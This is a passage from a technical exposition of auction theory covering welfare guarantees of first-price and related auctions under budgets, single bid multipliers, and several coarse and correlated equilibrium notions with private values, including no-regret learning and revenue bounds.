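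This cannot happen with one item. At most one bidder can make a profit in a mixed equilibrium, because two profitable bidders would need the same lowest bid, and a bid close to it would almost never win. On the grid, a bidder who bids 0 on one item is winning others at the same time, so she has no reason to compete for it. No bidder on the grid overbids, so ruling out overbidding does not improve the guarantee. The inefficiency requires non-additive values, since *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* shows that all mixed equilibria are fully efficient when values are additive.

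### One multiplier for every item

When each bidder must scale all her values by one number, the guarantee falls to 0.632 even for pure equilibria. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that the guarantee for the best pure equilibrium is also exactly 0.632, so a coordinator who could choose among equilibria could not guarantee more.

A small example shows where the loss comes from. A large bidder values three items at 1 each. Nobody else wants the first item. Two identical small bidders value the second item at slightly more than 1/2, and another two value the third at slightly more than 2/3. Each small bidder bids her full value, since her rival would outbid her otherwise. If the large bidder bids 0, she wins the first item for free and earns 1. To win the second item as well, she must use a multiplier above 1/2, which also makes her pay more than 1/2 for the first, so she earns slightly less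 than 2 × 1/2 = 1. To win all three, she must use a multiplier above 2/3, and she earns slightly less than 3 × 1/3 = 1. She therefore bids 0, and welfare is about 1 + 1/2 + 2/3 = 2.17 out of a possible 3, or 72%.

In general there are *N* free items and *M* contested ones, and the small bidders who want the *k*-th contested item value it at slightly more than k/(N + k). Winning the first *k* contested items would earn the large bidder slightly less than

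(N + k)(1 − k/(N + k)) = N,

which she gets anyway by bidding 0. She therefore wins no contested item in any pure equilibrium. With 10 free and 17 contested items, welfare is about 64% of the optimum. The share tends to 1 − 1/e as the market grows, provided that *M* stays close to (e − 1)N.

With that proportion, the fraction of items that cost at most *x* approaches (1/e)/(1 − x). This is the same price distribution as in the coarse correlated equilibrium, but here nothing is random. The prices vary across items instead, and the large bidder cannot respond to the differences because she has only one multiplier.

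The matching guarantee uses the random bid from the smoothness proof as a random multiplier. Because the multiplier does not depend on anyone else's values, the argument for private deviations extends the bound to Bayes-Nash equilibria under any prior. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues leave that setting for future work. They also prove that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete.

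### Budgets

When bidders have budgets, the benchmark is liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's expected value only up to her budget. The cap applies after averaging, so an item worth more than a bidder's budget can still count in full if she wins it rarely enough. Suppose Alice values an item at 100 and has a budget of 20, while Bob values it at 30 and has no budget limit. Always giving the item to Alice yields a liquid welfare of 20, and always giving it to Bob yields 30. The best choice is to give it to Alice with probability 0.2 and to Bob otherwise, which yields 20 + 24 = 44.

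Kroll and colleagues (2026) study coarse correlated equilibria in this setting, where each bidder's expected payment must stay within her budget and no bidder can gain by committing to a random bid whose expected payment also stays within it. Their results are below, converted to shares of the optimal liquid welfare.

| Format | Valuations | Without budgets | With budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous first-price | XOS | 0.632 | 0.457 |
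| Simultaneous first-price | Subadditive | 0.5 | between 0.333 and 0.457 |
| Simultaneous first-price, one multiplier | Additive | 0.632 | 0.457 |
| Simultaneous second-price* | Any | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Simultaneous all-pay | Subadditive | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Identical units, winners pay their bids | Decreasing marginal values | 0.632 | 0.457 |
| Identical units, winners pay the highest losing bid* | Decreasing marginal values | 0.457 | 0.457 |
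| Advertising positions, winners pay their bids | Value per click | 0.632 | 0.457 |
| Advertising positions, generalised second-price* | Value per click | 0.433 | 0.387 |

The asterisks mark formats in which a winner may pay less than she bid. For these formats, the figures cover only equilibria in which each bidder's winning bids, on average, do not exceed her liquid value. All figures are exact except the range for subadditive bidders.

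#### Where 0.457 comes from

Let a bidder deviate by bidding a random fraction *t* of her value, with density μ/(1 − t) between 0 and 1 − e^(−1/μ). For μ = 1 this is the bid from the original smoothness proof. Against a highest rival bid of *r*, she expects at least

λv − μr, where λ = μ(1 − e^(−1/μ)).

A smaller μ gives less weight to the price but also secures a smaller share of the value.

For each bidder, let L_i be her liquid value in equilibrium, V_i her liquid value in the optimum, and P_i her expected payment. If her expected value in equilibrium reaches her budget, then L_i equals the budget, so L_i ≥ V_i and no deviation is needed. Otherwise, L_i is her utility plus her payment, and the equilibrium condition gives

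L_i ≥ λV_i − μC_i + P_i,

where C_i is the expected sum of the highest rival bids on the items she gets in the optimum. The C_i add up to at most the total revenue. Solving for V_i and summing over all bidders gives

Opt is at most the sum of L_i over capped bidders, plus the sum of (L_i − P_i)/λ over the other bidders, plus μ/λ times the sum of all P_i.

No bidder pays more than her liquid value, so a capped bidder adds at most (1 + μ/λ)L_i to the right-hand side, and any other bidder adds at most L_i/λ, as long as μ is at most 1. The two factors are equal when λ + μ = 1, which happens at μ ≈ 0.543, so equilibrium liquid welfare is at least λ ≈ 0.457 of the optimum.

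The guarantee is lower than 0.632 because the capped bidders' money counts twice, once as the liquid value they already have and once as the prices that keep other bidders from their optimal items. With the original bid, μ = 1, the proof would guarantee only 0.387. The bound of 0.457 is exact for first-price auctions, even with a single item.

#### Formats that lose nothing

Simultaneous second-price auctions guarantee one half for any valuations, including those with complements, with or without budgets. A bidder can bid many times the expected highest rival bid on every item she wants, and she then almost always wins the whole bundle and pays only what her rivals bid. In a first-price auction she would pay her own large bids, and almost all of the welfare can be lost when there are complements. The second-price guarantee depends on the condition on winning bids, which restricts the equilibria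 it covers but not the deviations bidders may consider.

When identical units sell at the highest losing bid, budgets make no difference either, because pure equilibria without budgets already fall to 0.457.

When bidders who maximise value instead of utility have budgets and each must use a single multiplier, their guarantee shrinks in proportion to the number of bidders, according to earlier work that Kroll and colleagues cite.

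### When a robust bound is also accurate

The first-price bounds of 0.632 all rest on the same price distribution, (1/e)/(1 − x). A smoothness proof makes no assumption about where these prices come from, so its bound is tight when equilibrium behaviour can produce them. A mediator can produce them with one item, as can two rivals who know that they have the same value. Independent bidders can produce them on a grid of items, and a single multiplier makes them possible even with fixed bids.

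The bound is too pessimistic when the bidders who set the low prices would prefer to change their bids. In a correlated equilibrium for one item, they would outbid each other until the price reached the second-highest value. With independent private values, the worst price distribution has the same form, but its constant rises from 1/e to 4/e². The strong bidder therefore earns more and loses the item less often.

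The number of items therefore predicts how far the guarantee falls better than the breadth of the equilibrium concept does. In congestion games, smoothness bounds are exact even for pure equilibria. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* suggests that in some auctions they are exact for mixed equilibria, so a researcher checking whether a smoothness bound is exact should first look for an inefficient mixed equilibrium. A first-price auction of a single item has no such equilibrium, and an analyst who can justify assuming correlated rather than coarse correlated equilibrium there can raise the guarantee from 63% to 100% of the optimal welfare.

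## Coarse correlated equilibria with private values

Coarse correlated equilibrium allows correlated bids but assumes fixed values, while Bayes-Nash equilibrium allows private values but assumes that bidders choose their bids independently. Repeated auctions often have both private values and correlated bids. An advertiser's value for a slot changes with each visitor to the page, and the programs that bid for rival advertisers all adjust to the same past auctions, which can correlate their bids. Extending coarse correlated equilibrium to this case requires specifying what the bids may depend on and what a bidder knows when she deviates. The welfare bounds hold under some of the resulting definitions but not others.

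### Lotteries over bidding rules

Suppose each bidder chooses a bidding rule in every round before she sees her value. The record of play is then a joint distribution D over combinations of rules s, and the values come from the prior independently of the rules.

D is a strategic-form coarse correlated equilibrium if no bidder gains by committing beforehand to a different rule. For every bidder *i* and every rule s_i′

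E[u_i(s(v); v_i)] ≥ E[u_i(s_i′(v_i), s_−i(v_−i); v_i)],

where the average runs over the rules and the values. D is an agent-normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium if the condition holds separately for each value v_i and each fixed bid a′:

E[u_i(s(v); v_i) | v_i] ≥ E[u_i(a′, s_−i(v_−i); v_i) | v_i].

The agent normal form gets its name from treating the same bidder with different values as different players, or agents, who each choose one bid. Averaging the agent-normal-form condition over v_i gives the strategic-form condition, so every agent-normal-form equilibrium is also a strategic-form equilibrium.

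The converse fails in a first-price auction where Alice values the item at 1 or 4 with equal probability, Bob values it at 0, and Alice wins ties. A coin toss, independent of Alice's value, decides whether both bid 0 or both bid 2. Her expected utilities are as follows.

| Alice's value | Following the coin | Always bidding 0 | Always bidding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

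Alice earns 1.5 on average by following the coin. If she instead committed to a bidding rule, she could earn at most 1.25, by bidding 0 when her value is 1 and either amount when it is 4. Bob never wins, and could win only by paying for something worthless to him. The coin toss is therefore a strategic-form coarse equilibrium. It is not an agent-normal-form coarse equilibrium, because Alice would rather always bid 0 when her value is 1. If her lower value were 2 or more, the coin toss would satisfy both definitions. Fujii (2023) uses a similar two-type game to show that the definitions differ, in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*.

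For correlated equilibria, the inclusion is reversed. In the strategic form, a mediator gives each bidder a rule with a bid for every possible value, and the bids for values she doesn't have may help her guess what the others were told. In the agent normal form, she sees only the bid for her actual value, so she has fewer ways to deviate and more distributions qualify. In the coarse versions, she sees no bids before deciding whether to deviate, and the agent normal form gives her more ways to deviate because she can do so at one value and follow the lottery at the others.

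### A mediator who asks for values

A mediator could also ask the bidders for their values and then recommend bids that depend on all the answers. The result is a communication equilibrium if no bidder gains by misreporting her value, by disobeying, or by doing both. Let π(v) be the distribution of recommended bids when the reports are v. For every value v_i, every false report v_i′ and every way φ of replacing a recommended bid,

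E[u_i(b; v_i) | v_i] ≥ E[u_i(φ(b_i′), b′_−i; v_i) | v_i],

where b comes from π(v_i, v_−i) and b′ from π(v_i′, v_−i).

A bidder may gain by lying and disobeying together even when neither helps alone. Suppose Alice and Bob are in a first-price auction, and the mediator tells both to bid the lower of the two reported values, with a tiny amount extra for the bidder who reported more. If both report truthfully, neither gains by disobeying, because the winner already pays as little as she can and the loser would have to pay more than the item is worth to him to win. A bidder who intends to obey gains nothing from lying, for the same reason as in a second-price auction. But Alice can report 0, which makes the mediator tell Bob to bid almost nothing, and then win by bidding a cent, so the scheme is not a communication equilibrium.

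It would work if the mediator already knew the bidders' values. Such an outcome is a Bayesian solution, in which bidders can deviate only by disobeying the mediator's recommendations. No lottery over bidding rules can produce it, because Alice's bid depends on Bob's value. Fujii calls a distribution strategy-representable if some lottery over bidding rules produces it, and uses this property to classify the definitions that Forges surveyed in her 1993 paper *Five legitimate definitions of correlated equilibrium in games with incomplete information*.

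| Concept | What the bids depend on | How a bidder may deviate |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic-form correlated | Her own value, through a rule | She sees her whole rule and changes it |
| Agent-normal-form correlated | Her own value, through a rule | She sees her bid and changes it |
| Communication | All reported values | She misreports, sees her bid and changes it |
| Bayesian solution | All true values | She sees her bid and changes it |
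| Strategic-form coarse | Her own value, through a rule | She commits to another rule |
| Agent-normal-form coarse | Her own value, through a rule | She commits to another bid at one value |
| Coarse Bayesian solution | All true values | She commits to another rule, or to another bid at one value |

Forges's fifth definition, the universal Bayesian solution, lets the mediator know more than all the bidders together.

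### Learning when values change every round

*No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* replaces each bidder with a population that has one member for each value she might have. In every round, each member picks a bid, one member of each population is drawn independently at random, and those drawn play the auction. The others earn nothing that round. Each member runs her own no-regret algorithm, which uses only her own payoffs as feedback and doesn't require knowledge of the prior. The results also hold if members play several auctions per period and each learns only her average payoff, which resembles the reports advertisers receive.

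A member learns only in rounds when she is drawn. If a bidder has ten equally likely values, each member therefore needs about ten times as many rounds as a bidder with a fixed value. In the earlier example with 101 possible bids, that is about 1.85 million rounds instead of 185,000.

The paper proves that, with probability 1, every limit of the record is an agent-normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium. The proof groups the rounds by the combination of rules that the bidders used. A combination that appears only finitely often has a vanishing share of the record. If a combination appears infinitely often, the values in its rounds are fresh draws, because the bidders chose their rules first, so the frequencies of those values converge to the prior. In the limit, the values are therefore independent of the rules, which leaves a lottery over rules. The no-regret condition for each member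 then becomes the agent-normal-form condition for her value.

The rules themselves can still be correlated with one another, because the algorithms react to a shared past.

#### Why the bound needs a mixture of rules

In the Bayes-Nash proof, each bidder samples values for her rivals and plays the deviation that suits them. For an auction that is (λ, μ)-smooth and any fixed combination of rules, these deviations earn a total of at least

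λ E[Opt] − μ E[R],

where R is the revenue under those rules. No step up to this point uses an equilibrium condition, so the inequality also holds on average over any lottery. The coarse condition then states that bidders earn at least as much as the deviations would. Every agent-normal-form coarse equilibrium therefore has at least λ/μ of the expected optimal welfare if the values are independent and μ is at least 1. The proof adds up over values, so the weaker strategic-form condition is enough. Simultaneous first-price auctions with XOS bidders keep their guarantee of 63%, and all-pay auctions keep theirs of 50%.

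With a fixed combination of rules, the rivals' bids depend only on the rivals' values, so they cannot respond to the deviating bidder's value. If bids could depend on everyone's values, rivals could bid high on whichever shirt Alice wants that day. Each bidder might then face a high price on exactly the item she aims for, and the prices that the proof subtracts could add up to more than the revenue.

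*No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* attributes this protection to a property that Forges had described, under which a bidder's own bid tells her nothing about the others' values beyond what her own value does. Fujii shows that strategy representability requires more. Suppose two players each have two types and two actions. A fair coin determines their actions, which are the same unless both players have their second type, in which case they are opposite. Each player is equally likely to take either action whatever the types are, so her action tells her nothing more about the other's type. But if each player follows a fixed rule from types to actions, and their actions match for the other three pairs of types, they must also match when both have their second type. No lottery over such rules can therefore produce this pattern.

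#### How long it takes

The paper also bounds the number of rounds after which average welfare is close to its guarantee. The bound grows in proportion to the number of combinations of rules. It is about 10³¹ rounds for two bidders with ten values and ten bids each, with values up to 1, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence. This seems far too pessimistic. The bound is so large because the paper tracks each combination of rules separately. But the difference between a round's payoff and its average over fresh values has mean zero given the past, so the average of these differences over T rounds shrinks at a rate of 1/√T, however many rules there are.

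#### Learning a communication equilibrium

Fujii designs an algorithm that reaches a smaller set. It bounds what a bidder could have gained by bidding as if she had some other value and then replacing each resulting bid with another. This regret grows only like

√(T · max(ln K, k ln k)),

where K is the number of values and *k* the number of bids. If every bidder runs the algorithm, the record approaches the communication equilibria that are also lotteries over rules. The smoothness bounds hold there even if the deviation depends on the bidder's own bid, as in the proofs for sequential auctions, which coarse equilibria do not cover. For strategic-form correlated equilibrium, Fujii's regret bound grows with the square root of the number of rules, which is ten billion for ten values and ten bids. Whether an efficient algorithm exists there is an open question.

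### Which versions keep their welfare bounds

*The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) compares the definitions on valid utility games. In these games each player picks an action, and welfare is a submodular function of the set of chosen actions that never falls when an action is added. Each player earns at least what her action adds to welfare, and total payoffs never exceed welfare. For example, volunteers might choose tasks, where each task counts once however many people do it and those people share the credit. Vetta introduced the class in 2002, with auctions of several items among its applications. When types are known, every coarse correlated equilibrium achieves at least half of the optimal welfare.

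The table gives the guarantees when types are private and there are *n* players.

| Equilibrium concept | Independent types | Correlated types |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-Nash | 1/2 | order 1/√n |
| Strategic-form and agent-normal-form, correlated or coarse | 1/2 | order 1/√n |
| Communication | 1/2 | order 1/√n |
| Bayesian solutions and their coarse versions | between 0.316 and 0.441 | order 1/√n |

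Communication equilibria need a different proof, since the recommendations depend on everyone's report and are not a lottery over rules. In Fujii's proof, the deviating player reports a random type drawn from the prior, ignores the recommendation, and plays the action that suits her true type and the types she samples for the others. The mediator never learns her true type, so the others' actions are independent of it, and the usual argument applies.

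#### A mediator who knows too much

Without that option to lie, the guarantee falls below one half. In one example, there are *n* tasks and *n* players. Half of the players are specialists, who can each do only one randomly drawn task. The rest are generalists, who can do any task. If a generalist and specialists do the same task, the generalist gets all the credit. In the optimum, the generalists do tasks that no specialist can do, and the players complete about 89% of the tasks.

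A mediator who knows the types can instead pair each generalist with a specialist and send the generalist to the specialist's task. Only about 39% of the tasks then get done, or 44% of the optimum. The generalist learns only that some specialist can do the recommended task. The other generalists' tasks are independent random draws, so any other task looks equally crowded and she has no reason to disobey. The specialists can't disobey because they have only one action. This is a Bayesian solution, but it isn't a communication equilibrium, because a specialist could report a different task so that the mediator sends the generalist there, and keep the credit for her own task.

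#### Correlated types

With correlated types, the loss comes from missing information rather than incentives. Suppose each player receives a list of *k* numbers between 1 and *n*. The lists are identical except at one random position, where the *n* players have *n* different numbers. Each player names a position on her list, and welfare is the number of different pairs of position and number that the group names. If everyone names the position where the lists differ, welfare is *n*. A player who sees only her own list can't tell which position that is, so she names it with probability 1/*k*. That position therefore adds *n*/*k* to expected welfare, and the others together add at most *k*. With 10,000 players and lists of 100 numbers, expected welfare is at most 200, or 2% of the optimum, even if the players want only to help one another.

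Single-item first-price auctions avoid this problem because the random bid used to prove the 63% guarantee depends only on the bidder's own value. Bidders can deviate to this bid under every definition in the table, so the guarantee holds for each definition under any prior, even if the equilibrium bids depend on everyone's values.

### When the coarse equilibrium is unique

Worst-case bounds matter less if only one equilibrium exists. Ahunbay and Bichler study first-price and all-pay auctions in which bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution F. Each format then has a single Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which is efficient. They ask whether it is also the only agent-normal-form coarse equilibrium.

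Their theorems cover lotteries in which every draw gives all bidders the same differentiable rule, with a bid of 0 at value 0. If the rules are strictly increasing, the Bayes-Nash equilibrium is the only coarse equilibrium in both formats. If a rule may also be flat over some range of values, the conditions differ:

- In the all-pay auction, uniqueness still holds if the inverse of F is strictly increasing and differentiable.
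- In the first-price auction, it holds if F is strictly concave, so that higher values are always less likely than lower ones.

For strictly increasing rules, the proof assigns weights to the possible deviations so that their weighted total gain equals a measure of distance between the lottery's bids and the Bayes-Nash bids. If no deviation has a positive gain, this distance must be 0.

Flat rules are a problem in first-price auctions because they let bidders pool at a low price. With two bidders and F(v) = v², which is convex, the Bayes-Nash bid is 2v/3. A bidder who won for certain at that price would earn v/3. If both always bid 0 and shared the item equally, each would earn v/2, so pooling is more attractive. Ahunbay and Bichler construct equilibria in which bidders with high values collude by pooling.

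A two-value example shows how such collusion survives fresh draws. Each of two bidders has value 0 or 1 with equal probability. Bidders with value 0 bid 0 and lose ties. Bidders with value 1 all bid the same random number *x*, where the probability that it is at most *y* is

G(y) = 1.27/(1 − y) − 1, for y between 0 and 0.365.

A bidder with value 1 who always bids *y* beats a rival with value 0 and a rival with value 1 who bids less. She wins with probability 1/2 + G(y)/2 = 0.635/(1 − y), so she earns 0.635 whatever *y* she picks. If she follows the lottery, she wins three quarters of the time at an average price of 0.153 and also earns 0.635, so neither bidder can gain by ignoring the lottery. The seller collects 0.115 on average, compared with 0.25 in the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, although welfare is optimal in both equilibria.

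On a finite grid of values and bids, coarse equilibria can be close to the Bayes-Nash equilibrium without coinciding with it. For two bidders on grids of up to 21 steps, Ahunbay and Bichler used linear programs to bound the distance between them. In all-pay auctions the distance shrank like one over the number of steps for every prior they tried. In first-price auctions it shrank only when F was concave. Their results suggest that weak concavity is enough, which would include uniform values, but bell-shaped distributions are not even weakly concave.

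The theorems cover only equilibria in which all bidders use the same rule, but independent learners have no reason to do so. Ahunbay and Bichler apply their result to self-play, where one learner trains on the assumption that all rivals use her current rule. In all-pay auctions with F(v) = v^α for any α > 0, her average play ends up near the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. For first-price auctions, they conclude that low regret alone does not rule out collusion, so a regulator would need to know more about the bidding software.

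### The lowest revenue when the seller doesn't know what bidders know

Zhang studies a seller whose item has the same value for every bidder, as an oil lease roughly does. The seller knows the distribution of that value, but not what the bidders know about it. Zhang's coarse revenue guarantee is the lowest expected revenue a first-price auction can earn, whatever the bidders know and whichever coarse equilibrium they play.

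Here a bidder can deviate only to one fixed bid that ignores her information, so the equilibrium condition is weaker than the agent-normal-form condition. The minimum is the same under both conditions because information can be split so that each bidder learns nothing from her piece alone. A deviation that uses the piece is then no better than a fixed bid.

#### The formula

The worst case has identical bids, so the problem reduces to a common bid H(v) at each value *v*. Let F and *f* be the distribution and density of the value, *m* its mean, N the number of bidders and R the revenue. Each bidder earns

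K = (m − R)/N.

A bidder who always bids slightly more than H(v) wins whenever the value is at most *v*, so she earns the integral of z f(z) from 0 to *v*, minus F(v)H(v). Revenue is lowest when these deviations earn exactly K, which gives

H(v) = (∫ z f(z) dz − K)/F(v),

with the integral running from 0 to *v*. Where this formula is negative, everyone bids 0. The expected value of H is the revenue R, and this condition determines K. Zhang proves that the solution is unique and that no coarse equilibrium brings in less.

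If the value is uniform between 0 and 1, then H(v) = v/2 − K/v. With two bidders, K is about 0.226 and everyone bids 0 when the value is below 0.673. The seller collects 0.047 on average for an item worth 0.50 on average. A bidder gains nothing by committing to a bid of a cent, because that bid wins only when the item is worth little.

If the value is certain to be 1, the formula reduces to the revenue bound for known values. Two bidders then pay 26% of the item's value, compared with 9% when the value is uncertain, so uncertainty reduces the seller's revenue by about two thirds.

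#### More bidders

The guarantee rises with every additional bidder. The bidders' surplus is split among more people, so each has less to lose by deviating, and the price must be higher to deter deviations. For uniform values, Zhang compares this guarantee with the one that Bergemann, Brooks and Morris found in 2017 for bidders who respond optimally to their information.

| Bidders | Optimal response to information | Coarse |
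|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 0.222 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.237 | 0.192 |
| 100 | 0.249 | 0.242 |

Both guarantees approach 0.25, half the average value. The distance to the limit shrinks like 1/N for bidders who respond optimally and like (ln N)/N for coarse equilibria.

For private values, Zhang gives a lower bound on revenue for any prior that treats the bidders symmetrically, using the same equations with the expected highest value in place of *m* in the formula for K. For two bidders with independent uniform values, the bound is about 0.018, while revenue in the Bayes-Nash equilibrium is 1/3. But the bound allows bids that depend on everyone's values and deviations that ignore the bidder's own value. Bidders who learn a separate bid for each freshly drawn value satisfy stricter conditions, so the seller's worst-case revenue against them may be considerably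 higher.
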